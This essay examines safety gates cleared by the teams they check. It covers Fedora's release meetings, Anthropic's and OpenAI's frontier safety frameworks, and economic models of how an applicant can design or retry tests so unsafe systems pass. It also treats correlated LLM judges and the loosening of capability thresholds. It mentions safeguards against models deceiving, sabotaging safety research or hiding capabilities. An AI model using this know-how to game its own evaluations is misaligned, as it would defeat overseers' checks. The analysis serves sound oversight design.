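# Safety gates that the gated team can clear itself, and how they erode

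## What a self-cleared gate is

A safety gate is a check that work must pass before a release or some other step can go ahead. The check can be a set of tests, a signature, a committee's vote or a written argument that a system is safe enough. Very often the people whose work must pass (the gated team) also operate part of the gate. They write the condition for passing, run the tests, judge the results, or decide when work that fails may go through anyway. Such a gate is self-cleared. Software companies use self-cleared gates for routine changes to live services, engineers use them for medical pumps and aircraft, and AI developers use them to decide whether a new model is safe to release.

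### One release, from criterion to decision

Most of these gates operate in private. Fedora Linux, a free operating system that volunteers build with staff of the software company Red Hat, is an exception because its makers decide in public meetings whether a new version is ready.

The Fedora Project publishes its conditions for a final release, with dates for many of the changes members have made to them. Some conditions are precise, such as a maximum size for each installation image. Others require judgment, such as the rule that the installer must handle any workable disk layout, which members have noted is "subject to a lot of on-the-fly interpretation". The Fedora Project's *Fedora Release Criteria* gives reasons for writing such rules down, including fewer subjective decisions at the last minute and less reliance on "gut level" feelings about whether to ship. The same page ranks the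 target date above release quality in the project's priorities.

The quality assurance team supplies most of the evidence. Red Hat's task list for validating Fedora 44 includes running the test cases, filing bugs, helping to determine which bugs block the release, and running the public meetings. Development, quality assurance and release engineering (the people who assemble the finished product) then decide together whether a bug breaks a criterion. If they agree that it does, the bug becomes a "blocker".

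The Fedora Project's *F44 Final Go/No-Go meeting* (2026) records a meeting on 16 April 2026 in which one member of the quality team both chaired and led the part on quality. Participants accepted an installer crash as a blocker because it had 31 open reports. They rejected a wifi fault because they could find only one report of it and someone present had the same chip working. They split four to four over a laptop whose screen went black when the user typed the disk password, and put the decision off. Four accepted blockers remained at the end, nobody proposed to waive all of them, and participants declared the release a "no-go". It slipped by a week, to 28 April.

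A week later the same groups had three candidate builds and two new security problems, as the minutes of the Fedora Project's *F44 Final Go/No-Go meeting #2* (2026) record. A new version of the Firefox browser fixed 271 security issues that its makers had not described, and a flaw in PackageKit, a tool for installing software, let an ordinary user run code with full control of the machine. Nobody at the meeting knew whether any of the 271 was serious enough to count under the criterion, so the groups decided it was more sensible to assume that at least one was. They accepted the PackageKit flaw as a blocker too. The two decisions ruled out two of the builds and left the third, which had been made the day before and already contained both fixes.

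Two other blockers had no fix, and participants waived both to later versions. One was an installer fault reported very late, and the other was a keyboard-layout bug whose fix depended on developers outside Fedora. Participants also judged the test coverage acceptable, although Red Hat had lost the employee who would have covered advanced storage and nobody had tried installing alongside Windows 11. No release engineer attended, so two participants said they "play releng on TV" and gave that group's approval themselves. Participants declared Fedora Linux 44 a "go" 77 minutes into the meeting.

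That procedure is looser than the Fedora Project's written rules for these meetings. Under those rules, the quality team must withhold approval if testing is incomplete, with "no room for discretion", and a representative of each group must declare the release ready. The gaps on 23 April were small and the participants recorded them openly, so calling the gate broken would be an overstatement. But while the rule on blockers was followed that evening, the people who wanted to ship relaxed the rules on testing and attendance.

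The Fedora Project also has written rules for exceptions. The groups may postpone a blocker if someone proposed it five days or fewer before the meeting, or if fixing it in reasonable time is impractical. They must first agree that the bug breaks a criterion and then decide separately whether to let it through, so the record shows a failure and a waiver rather than a pass. The project's engineering steering committee can overrule them in one direction, by declaring any bug a blocker without the usual review.

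### The parts of a gate

The criterion is the written condition for passing. Evidence is whatever people present to show whether the work meets the criterion, and the argument links the evidence to the criterion, for example by explaining why 31 crash reports amount to a breach of the rule on disk layouts. The approver is the person or body that decides whether the work meets the criterion. Authority to refuse means that others may not ignore the approver's "no"; without it, the approver is an adviser. An exception, which aerospace engineers call a waiver, is permission to proceed with work that fails the criterion. Outside review is scrutiny by people who do not belong to the organisation.

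A gate is self-cleared if the gated team, or someone who answers for its results, sets the criterion, supplies the evidence, gives approval, or grants exceptions, even if they do only one of these. This category is very wide, because even regulators often rely on tests that the applicant ran. Knowing that a gate is self-cleared therefore reveals little about how well it works. That depends on which of these roles the team has and, if it supplies the evidence, how often its tests pass something unsafe.

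### Three fields that rely on them

When a developer proposes a change to software, automated tests run on it and a colleague reads and approves it, a step called peer review. Many companies add a change advisory board, a committee outside the development team that approves changes to live software. In a staged rollout, engineers then give the new version to a small share of users and widen the release only if nothing breaks, so each widening is a small gate. Regulations often require segregation of duties, meaning that someone other than the author must approve a change. DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, recommends meeting that requirement through peer review and leaving the board to coordinate teams and weigh larger business decisions.

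Engineers of hazardous systems write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice grew out of disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, works through a simplified example, a pump that gives patients insulin. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The case must first define which pump it covers, what counts as routine use, and what "adequately safe" means. Here it means that the makers have reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. The argument then splits the top claim by hazard, with separate claims for low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. It keeps splitting claims until a piece of evidence can support each one directly.

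AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. The frameworks centre on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards in place. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve such policies in December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The frameworks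 were voluntary at first. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it, but METR's extract from the law shows that developers still define their own thresholds and describe how they do so.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, covers every part of a gate in one text, so it is easy to compare with Fedora's gate. Its gate centres on a risk report about the dangers of the company's models, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The Long-Term Benefit Trust in the table appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

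| Part | Fedora Project, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Members propose and adopt rules in public | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the Trust |
| Evidence | Quality team and other testers | Staff, with outside evaluators "as appropriate" |
| Argument | Participants debate each bug | Internal experts draft the risk report |
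| Approver | Three groups inside the project | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Authority to refuse | Any of the three groups; the steering committee can add blockers | The same two officers; also the board and Trust, if the case leans heavily on competitors' models posing similar risks |
| Exceptions | The same three groups, on two written grounds | The company may depart from the safeguards it has described if it tracks and reports noteworthy departures |
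| Outside review | None required | Required for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, or at the Trust's request |

### Degrees of self-clearance

The extreme case is a developer who approves their own change. The gate then adds only a pause in which the developer might reconsider. If a colleague on the same team approves the change, they can catch what the author missed, but they work to the same release date and will soon want their own changes approved in return. A manager has more power to stop the work but is often less willing to use it, having promised the date to someone higher up. Separate internal groups, such as Fedora's quality team or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, are further from the work but still belong to the organisation that wants to release it.

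An outside reviewer chosen by the developer is even further removed from the gated team. Anthropic rules out reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and the Trust must approve the choice. The developer still controls approval unless someone else chooses the reviewer and the reviewer can refuse approval. Even then, the developer usually controls the evidence. In some industries, the required independence depends on the risk, as it does for safety assessments of car components under ISO 26262, according to ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* for electronics suppliers.

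The more independent reviewers on this scale do not always have more power to stop a change or a release. A colleague doing peer review can often keep a change out of the product until the author fixes it. Anthropic's outside reviewers are far more independent than that colleague, but they cannot stop a release. They normally receive the risk report after the two officers have approved it, and the company asks them for public comments within 30 days.

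### Binding gates and ritual gates

A binding gate changes what an organisation releases, when, or in what state, compared with having no gate. A ritual gate changes none of these, although people carry out all its steps. Fedora's gate was binding on 16 April, when it delayed the project by a week even though keeping to schedule was one of the project's own priorities.

A gate can be binding without being useful. The Fedora Project's list of automatic blockers includes a default desktop background that matches one from either of the last two versions, so a reused background could in principle delay a release of the operating system.

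Hawkins's example of the ritual kind is a safety case that engineers write after the design is finished. By then the argument can no longer influence the design, and all the pressure is to show that the system is safe. Charles Haddon-Cave found a safety case of this sort in his official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, and called it "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise".

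A gate can also constrain a team without ever refusing anything, because teams that know the criterion fix problems before they apply. In a small example from Fedora's second meeting, the Firefox and PackageKit problems had already been fixed when the meeting accepted them as blockers. The fixes had entered the final build the day before, after people proposed the problems as blockers. Anthropic similarly says its own policy worked as a "forcing function", in which a public goal gets teams to do safety work that competes with commercial priorities. That is the company's judgement of itself, but the mechanism is believable.

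It also makes gates hard to assess from outside. A gate may have no refusals on record because it is a ritual, or because teams understand it so well that they never submit a failing product. Outsiders can tell which only if they can see what the team changed before it applied. Fedora numbers its candidate builds and lists what went into each, but companies seldom publish anything comparable.

### Why organisations choose them

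The usual defence of self-cleared gates is that the people who built a system know best where it is weak. DORA warns that members of a change advisory board may be too far from a change to understand its implications. Hawkins wants developers involved because building the safety argument should make them think about why their system is safe and when it isn't. These are strong reasons to let the gated team supply the evidence and draft the argument, but much weaker reasons to let it give the approval as well.

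Approval by outside boards or senior managers also slows software delivery, according to DORA, which found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release changes in larger batches, which do more damage when they go wrong. This is useful evidence about ordinary software, where failures are frequent and engineers can usually reverse them, but weak evidence about rare and irreversible harm, which would barely affect the rate of failed changes.

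Secrecy matters most to AI developers. Anthropic lists trade secrets among its reasons for redacting risk reports, along with details that someone could exploit to cause harm. Its policy addresses this by having outside reviewers sign confidentiality terms, so they can see the report with almost nothing removed. A more practical obstacle is the shortage of outside reviewers. Anthropic describes outside review of its reports as an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. The company thinks it would probably be best for the industry as a whole if third parties decided whether a developer's safety argument is good enough.

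## How much a gate filters when the applicant runs the test

As long as outside reviewers are scarce, gated teams will keep running most of the tests that decide whether their own work passes. Economists have worked out how much an approver can learn from such tests. The main measure is the false pass rate, the share of unsafe items that the gate lets through. It can be high even if nobody lies and the approver knows exactly what the applicant (the gated team seeking approval) is doing.

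### Designing the test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who decides how to investigate a defendant and must report the full outcome to a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The same arithmetic applies to a developer who designs a safety test and an approver who wants to release only safe systems.

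Suppose the developer and the approver both believe that 30 in 100 such systems are safe, and the approver will approve any system that is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test, the approver refuses everything. With a perfect test, the approver approves the 30 safe systems. The developer can get more approvals with a weaker test, which safe systems always pass and unsafe ones pass 3/7 of the time. Then 30 of the 70 unsafe systems pass along with the 30 safe ones. A system that has passed is exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the approver approves all 60, twice as many as with the perfect test.

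The approver knows that 3/7 of the unsafe systems pass the test, but still can't do better than follow the result. Even so, the gate doesn't make the approver right more often. Refusing all 100 systems would have been the right decision for 70 of them. With the test, the approver correctly refuses 40 and correctly approves 30, which is also 70 correct decisions.

If a system has probability p of being safe before the test, and the gate requires probability b, the developer can set the false pass rate (the share of unsafe systems that pass) as high as p/(1 − p) × (1 − b)/b. At that rate, the systems that pass are just safe enough on average to meet the requirement.

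| Probability of safety before the test | Bar | False pass rate | Share approved | Unsafe share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| 30% | 90% | 5% | 33% | 10% |
| 90% | 95% | 47% | 95% | 5% |
| 90% | 99% | 9% | 91% | 1% |

The third row is closer to most real gates, where people expect the work to be fine. Out of 1,000 systems, the test passes all 900 safe ones and 47 of the 100 unsafe ones. Only 5% of the approved systems are unsafe, so the gate's record looks good, but it has missed almost half of the unsafe systems. If the approver already thought a system was 96% likely to be safe, the developer would have no reason to run an informative test.

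A higher bar helps a great deal, as the table shows, but only if the approver sticks to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that an approver who could commit in advance to refusing whenever any doubt remained would force the other side to run a fully informative test. But an approver who would be content with 95% will be tempted to approve a system that is 97% likely to be safe, even after promising to refuse it, and a developer who expects this will design the test accordingly. This is one reason to fix a criterion in writing before anyone has results.

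The example also depends on honest reporting, but not on full disclosure. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the developer may withhold results, as long as the approver knows which test the developer ran and can verify any result the developer shows, because the approver then treats a withheld result as a fail.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* deals with official reports that someone may have tampered with, where the reader cannot tell whether this has happened. Suppose that in the 30% example there is also a 20% chance that the developer can rewrite a fail as a pass. To keep a reported pass believable, the developer must design a stricter test, which unsafe systems pass 2/7 of the time. Counting forged passes, the overall false pass rate stays at 3/7. If the chance of tampering is above 3/7, even a perfect test cannot make a system with a reported pass likely enough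 to be safe to meet the 50% bar. The approver then refuses every system, including the safe ones, so developers also have an interest in reports they cannot alter.

An approver who adds a check of its own gains only if the developer did not plan for the check or if it is too strong for the developer to offset. In the original example, even a little extra information after a pass would help the approver if the developer's test stayed the same. A spot check that catches one unsafe system in five, and never faults a safe one, would cut the false pass rate from 43% to 34%. But a developer who knows the check is coming can loosen the first test until 54% of unsafe systems pass it, and the spot check then brings the figure back down to 43%.

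These results assume that the approver reasons perfectly about the test's design, which people don't always do. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants playing researchers selected their samples much as theory predicted, but those playing evaluators departed significantly from the theory. The participants playing researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample. An approver who misreads the design can end up worse off than one who refuses everything.

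### Retrying until something passes

A developer can also run a good test several times without changing it. If an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing on each attempt, and failed attempts are ignored, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Over ten attempts, the chance rises to about 65%.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody changes the system between them. A team that fixes the fault before retrying is using the gate as intended. Retrying an unchanged system doesn't help if the test gives the same result every time, so the calculation applies to tests whose results depend partly on chance, such as those that sample a few cases from many.

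An approver who knows there were five attempts can easily correct for them by looking at all five results, or by requiring a test that unsafe systems pass only 2.1% of the time. The stricter test brings an unsafe system's chance of passing at least once in five attempts back to 10%. Correcting is harder when the approver doesn't know how many attempts there were.

In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) work through an example in which half of all products are good and the buyer needs to be 75% sure that a product is good before buying it. Only the seller knows how many tests they can run. Suppose the average is five, and the seller uses a test that good products always pass and bad ones pass one time in eleven. The seller repeats the test as often as possible and shows the buyer one result, choosing a pass if there was one. A buyer who took that pass at face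 value would think the product 92% likely to be good. The true figure is 75%, because a third of the bad products pass at least once.

The seller could have achieved the same false pass rate, one third, with a single public test. So hidden retries need not make the gate worse, provided the approver expects them and has a fair idea of how common they are, because the seller then has to make each test stricter to compensate. The gate does get worse when an approver treats the best of five results as if it were the only one.

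Suspicion can hurt the applicant as well. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies an applicant who announces one test publicly and may then run others in private. At a yes-or-no gate, a pass earns everything the applicant wants, so the applicant gains nothing from further tests. But if the approver can also allow a limited release, an applicant who has earned one could run another test and report it only if the result justified a full release. An approver who suspects this will mark down the first result when no second one appears. If the approver is unsure enough about how many extra tests the applicant could run, the applicant ends up worse off than if it could run only the announced test.

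The problem goes away when the approver knows the maximum number of extra tests, because the applicant can then account for every one. In practice, a complete log of test runs would give the approver that number. A reporting requirement alone may not be enough. Dai and colleagues cite a count of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to submit results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2018 and 2019, of which only 40.9% met the one-year deadline.

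An applicant who keeps a complete log still has the advantage of choosing when to stop testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a case where every result is public as soon as it arrives. The applicant keeps testing while the evidence is inconclusive and asks for approval as soon as the evidence meets the approver's bar. If testing takes no resources and nobody minds waiting, the outcome is the same as when the applicant designs the test, even though the test here is an ordinary one. If each system starts with a 30% chance of being safe and the bar is 50%, 60 out of 100 systems reach the bar, and half of those are unsafe.

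When testing costs money, the applicant also gives up sooner. Suppose they abandon a system once its probability of being safe falls to 10%. Then 50 of 100 systems reach the bar, including 25 of the 70 unsafe ones, a false pass rate of 36%. But the applicant also abandons five of the 30 safe systems.

An approver can take back control of when testing stops in two ways. It can reject the request and ask for more evidence, a power the FDA gained under a 1938 law, or it can commit to a standard before the research starts, as the FDA has been able to do since 1962. If testing is free and delay does no harm, either power leads to full information and no errors. When testing costs money, a higher bar makes applicants give up earlier, so an approver who can commit does best to set a somewhat lower bar than one who keeps asking for more evidence.

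Henry and Ottaviani find that, if testing is costly enough, the applicant and the approver are better off in total when the applicant decides when to stop testing. This is a serious argument against heavy gates for useful products. However, the total includes the applicant's gain from approval and leaves out everyone except the two parties, so the argument applies to a safety gate only if the approver bears the full harm of a bad release.

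### Adding a second approver

Suppose two approvers each miss 20% of unsafe items, and either can block an item. If their mistakes are independent, both miss an unsafe item only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the second copies the first, both miss it 20% of the time and the second signature adds nothing. For cases in between, the probability that both miss it is m² + r × m(1 − m), where m is the share each one misses and r is the correlation between their mistakes. A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the figure for independent approvers.

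The gate must also require approval from both approvers. If the applicant needs only one yes, two independent approvers let through 36% of unsafe items, which is more than one approver would alone. Going to a second approver after the first refuses is another form of retrying.

Double checks in hospitals can be far from independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on medication checks, cites an observational study in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse had seen or heard the first nurse's answer, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

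Nurses may have sensible reasons for this. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, found that the causes included short staffing and familiarity. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is usually true, but if the dose was wrong on Wednesday, the same reasoning would let the mistake through every later check. The remedy in the review is for the second nurse to check the dose against the original order before seeing the first nurse's work.

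Two people with the same training can overlook the same thing without copying each other, and so can two AI models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the mistakes of ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. At that correlation, the ten judges are equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones. By the usual formula for averaging correlated judgments, adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that figure above 4.8. For the two approvers above, a correlation of 0.21 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, from 4% to 7.4%.

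Choosing better judges does not necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes were substantially more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when one model checks another and they agree, nobody gets a warning, whether they are both correct or share the same error. An organisation can tell which is the case only by testing them on cases where it already knows the answer. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of such cases to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. At a safety gate, that would mean sending known unsafe items through both approvers and counting how many get past each and how many get past both.

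Extra approvers can also change how hard everyone works. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear plants. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards might produce less security, since one fault can defeat several guards at once, each guard may leave the work to the others, and people who feel protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated these three effects in a simple security system and found support for two of them. If an approver misses 20% of unsafe items when working alone but 45% when a colleague also checks, two approvers together let through about 20%, the same as one working alone.

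### Approving without looking

The approvers so far have all at least read the evidence, and *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why many others don't. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which projects are good. If the superior finds out, they choose the project they prefer. If not, they accept the subordinate's proposal, because it is good for the superior on average and their own guess would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior could still say no.

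Suppose an approver needs a day to examine a submission properly, catches every unsafe one they examine, and approves any they don't have time to examine. With ten submissions in a five-day week, half are approved unexamined, and the false pass rate is 50%. With 50 submissions, the rate is 90%, even though the approver has the same power to veto.

Trust has a similar effect. In the model, the superior's gain from investigating is (1 − αe)B, where B is the value of the best project to the superior, e is the chance that the subordinate is well informed, and α is the share of B that the superior gets on average from the subordinate's favourite project. If e is 90% and α is 80%, the superior gains 28% of B by investigating. If α is only 50%, the gain is 55% of B. Checking a trusted team less is reasonable, but α is an average, and a team that is right nearly every time can still occasionally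 propose a disastrous project.

Deadlines weaken the gate further. The sooner a product will become obsolete, the less time a superior will spend examining it, and a superior who trusts the subordinate enough will approve it without looking. A subordinate with a doubtful project may therefore gain by submitting it late. The superior can guard against this by treating lateness as a warning sign.

Sharing the job among several superiors can also reduce checking, because each gets only part of the benefit. Suppose one superior alone would examine half of all submissions, and each additional check takes more effort than the last. Two superiors who split the benefit would examine 20% each, but only 36% between them because some submissions would be examined twice.

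Aghion and Tirole see some benefit in a superior who cannot check everything. Subordinates have more reason to investigate projects themselves, since their proposals are more likely to go through. In their model, the best-run firm is always somewhat overloaded. The argument is persuasive for choosing investments or new products, but less so for a safety gate, because a team whose proposals go through unexamined has little reason to look for faults that would stop them.

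Smaller workloads and longer deadlines give the approver a chance to become informed. If some proposals would do real harm, an approver who is still uninformed can refuse until the applicant provides verifiable evidence that theirs is not one of them. Fedora's rule that the quality team must withhold approval when testing is incomplete works this way. It stops the approver from approving proposals they know too little about, but it also makes them depend on the applicant's evidence, so it matters again who designed the test.

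### Penalties, reputation and repeated dealings

In the basic versions of these models, the applicant gets the same reward for approval whether or not the system is safe. In reality, an unsafe release can bring lawsuits and lost customers. Suppose approval is worth one unit to a developer, and each unsafe release later costs it an average of L units. In this simple case, if L is less than one, the developer still gains from every unsafe system that passes, so it designs the same test as it would with no penalty. It wants a perfect test once L is more than one. If harm comes to light only one time in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the developer's gain from approval to change the test.

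High penalties can also stop people from developing things that would mostly benefit others. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare liability with prior approval and with the power to withdraw a product later. They conclude that liability should be set aside for activities with large benefits to outsiders, and used to discourage excessive experimentation where those benefits are small. They also conclude that prior approval, where used, should be lenient. These conclusions apply better to products that regulators can withdraw than to products that cause irreversible harm.

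A developer that would lose its good reputation after a bad release faces a kind of penalty. But a good reputation also raises the approver's starting belief that a system is safe, which weakens the gate. If the approver requires 95% confidence, a developer whose systems are 90% likely to be safe can get 47% of its unsafe ones approved, as in the table. If its record raises that starting belief to 94%, it can get 82% of them approved. To compensate, the approver would have to raise the bar as the developer's record improved, but people usually lower it for a team they trust.

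Repeated dealings help more if the approver keeps records. An approver who expects 5% of approved systems to prove unsafe, and finds that 15% do, has reason to suspect hidden retries or a weaker test than the one described. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2025) sets out the conditions under which a record of decisions is consistent with someone having designed the evidence to influence those decisions. When the decision is yes or no, the signs are that the gate never refuses a safe system and that approved systems are, on average, only just safe enough to approve. An organisation may be unable to check for the first sign if it never releases refused systems, because it may have no way to know whether they were safe.

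## Rewriting and reinterpreting the pass criterion

The calculations so far keep the approver's bar fixed, but they also show that where 90% of systems are safe, lowering the bar from 99% to 95% raises the false pass rate from 9% to 47%. A developer that controls the wording of the criterion can therefore let more unsafe systems through without breaking any rule.

A gated team can amend the text of its pass criterion, read the existing text more narrowly, replace a fixed rule with its own judgement, or make the rule depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good case to follow because the company keeps old versions online and publishes a log of its changes, usually with reasons. In the table, "easier" means the new version requires less of the company before it may proceed.

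| Version | In effect from | Main changes | Proceeding becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version | – |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer interval between evaluations; a reasoned case instead of fixed tests; a new threshold for AI research | Mostly easier |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
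| 2.2 | May 2025 | More insiders left out of the security standard | Easier |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No commitment to pause; new risk reports and public safety goals | Easier, with more to publish |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Reworded threshold for AI research | Little different |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside review | Harder |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefined threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
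| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; a duty to disclose redactions | Mostly easier |

### Amending the text

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had let its teams improve at eliciting the models' capabilities. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones.

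That reason is sensible, since a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability. But it would have been just as sensible if the evaluations had been on time, and the extra three months are about thirty times as long as the delay. The policy also kept its requirement for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. The longer interval therefore mattered most for improvements that developers make after the main training run.

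The same review listed three other shortfalls. Anthropic had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. In one area, the tests could not establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic responded to the missing techniques by starting to track such gaps. In the other three cases, including the late evaluations, it changed or clarified the policy. The company judged that all four had posed minimal risk and concluded, among other lessons, that its policies needed more flexibility. It deserves credit for disclosing the shortfalls voluntarily, but if a team changes its rules more often than its practices, the rules will become easier to follow each year.

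The May 2025 amendment was a single footnote about the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, which protects against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

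Anthropic argued that the biological and chemical danger it had in mind came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to get that through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request) than through a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. This may well be right, but Anthropic didn't say in the log whether its security would have met the old wording, which is what an outsider would most want to know eight days before a release. Anthropic brought insiders back into the policy in 2026, when it recommended that the whole industry guard against malicious employees once AI can automate research, but it did not commit to meeting that standard alone.

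An amendment can also narrow a criterion in one respect and broaden it in another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set a threshold for AI that could significantly help well-supported teams make weapons capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the AI must be able to replace the scarce specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, which is a narrower condition, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the new wording reasonable as a main scenario but worried about considering only that scenario.

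### Narrowing the reading

A developer can get the effect of amending its safety framework by reinterpreting the existing text. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

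The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, read the rule as applying to any model with a high cyber rating. On that reading, GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards before release, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model.

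Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. This is the stronger objection, because it holds even if OpenAI's interpretation is what the drafters always meant. When a developer publishes its interpretation alongside a model that passes under it, outsiders can't tell whether that interpretation was the original one.

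The extra condition also made the decision depend on weaker evidence. OpenAI had already rated the model's cyber risk as high, so the Midas Project's reading required no further measurement. Under OpenAI's reading, the decision depended on autonomy, for which the company said it had no definitive test, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes it harder to say confidently that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy in the framework's sense, though it doesn't prove that the model had it. OpenAI maintained that it had complied with California's Senate Bill 53.

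Fedora's volunteers faced a similar gap two months later with the undisclosed Firefox bugs, and chose the strict reading. This was easy for them because a build with the fixes already existed, whereas OpenAI would have had to hold back a model or build new safeguards. To avoid choosing under that pressure, a developer can write down in advance that unclear wording counts against release until someone amends it.

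### Replacing fixed rules with judgement

Anthropic specified evaluations in advance in the first version of its policy. In version 2.0 it asked instead for an affirmative case, a reasoned argument that a model is far enough from a capability threshold. The company argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped some numbers from its testing method, including the sixfold margin, because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure.

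The 2023 policy had automatically required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate and adapt autonomously. Version 2.0 also changed this rule, making the ability a "checkpoint" that prompted more evaluation and faster preparation. Anthropic said it no longer believed the abilities it first had in mind required the stronger safeguards.

Fixed tests go out of date quickly in this field, and a team learns little from running an obsolete one. But dropping them makes it easier for the gated team to choose tests its model will pass, because the team already knows a good deal about the model when it chooses, and the approver has no earlier list to compare the tests with. A developer could keep most of the flexibility by registering its tests shortly before each evaluation and explaining any departures afterwards.

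As the models improved, it became harder to judge whether they had crossed a capability threshold. Version 2.1 had set a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross once it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, basing this finding partly on a survey of its own employees. The company admitted that the threshold was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

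Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI policy organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously used this measure for the next threshold up, AI R&D-5, and that crossing the old threshold would have obliged the company to present an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 contains no such obligation, although it recommends a "strong argument" from every developer at the new threshold.

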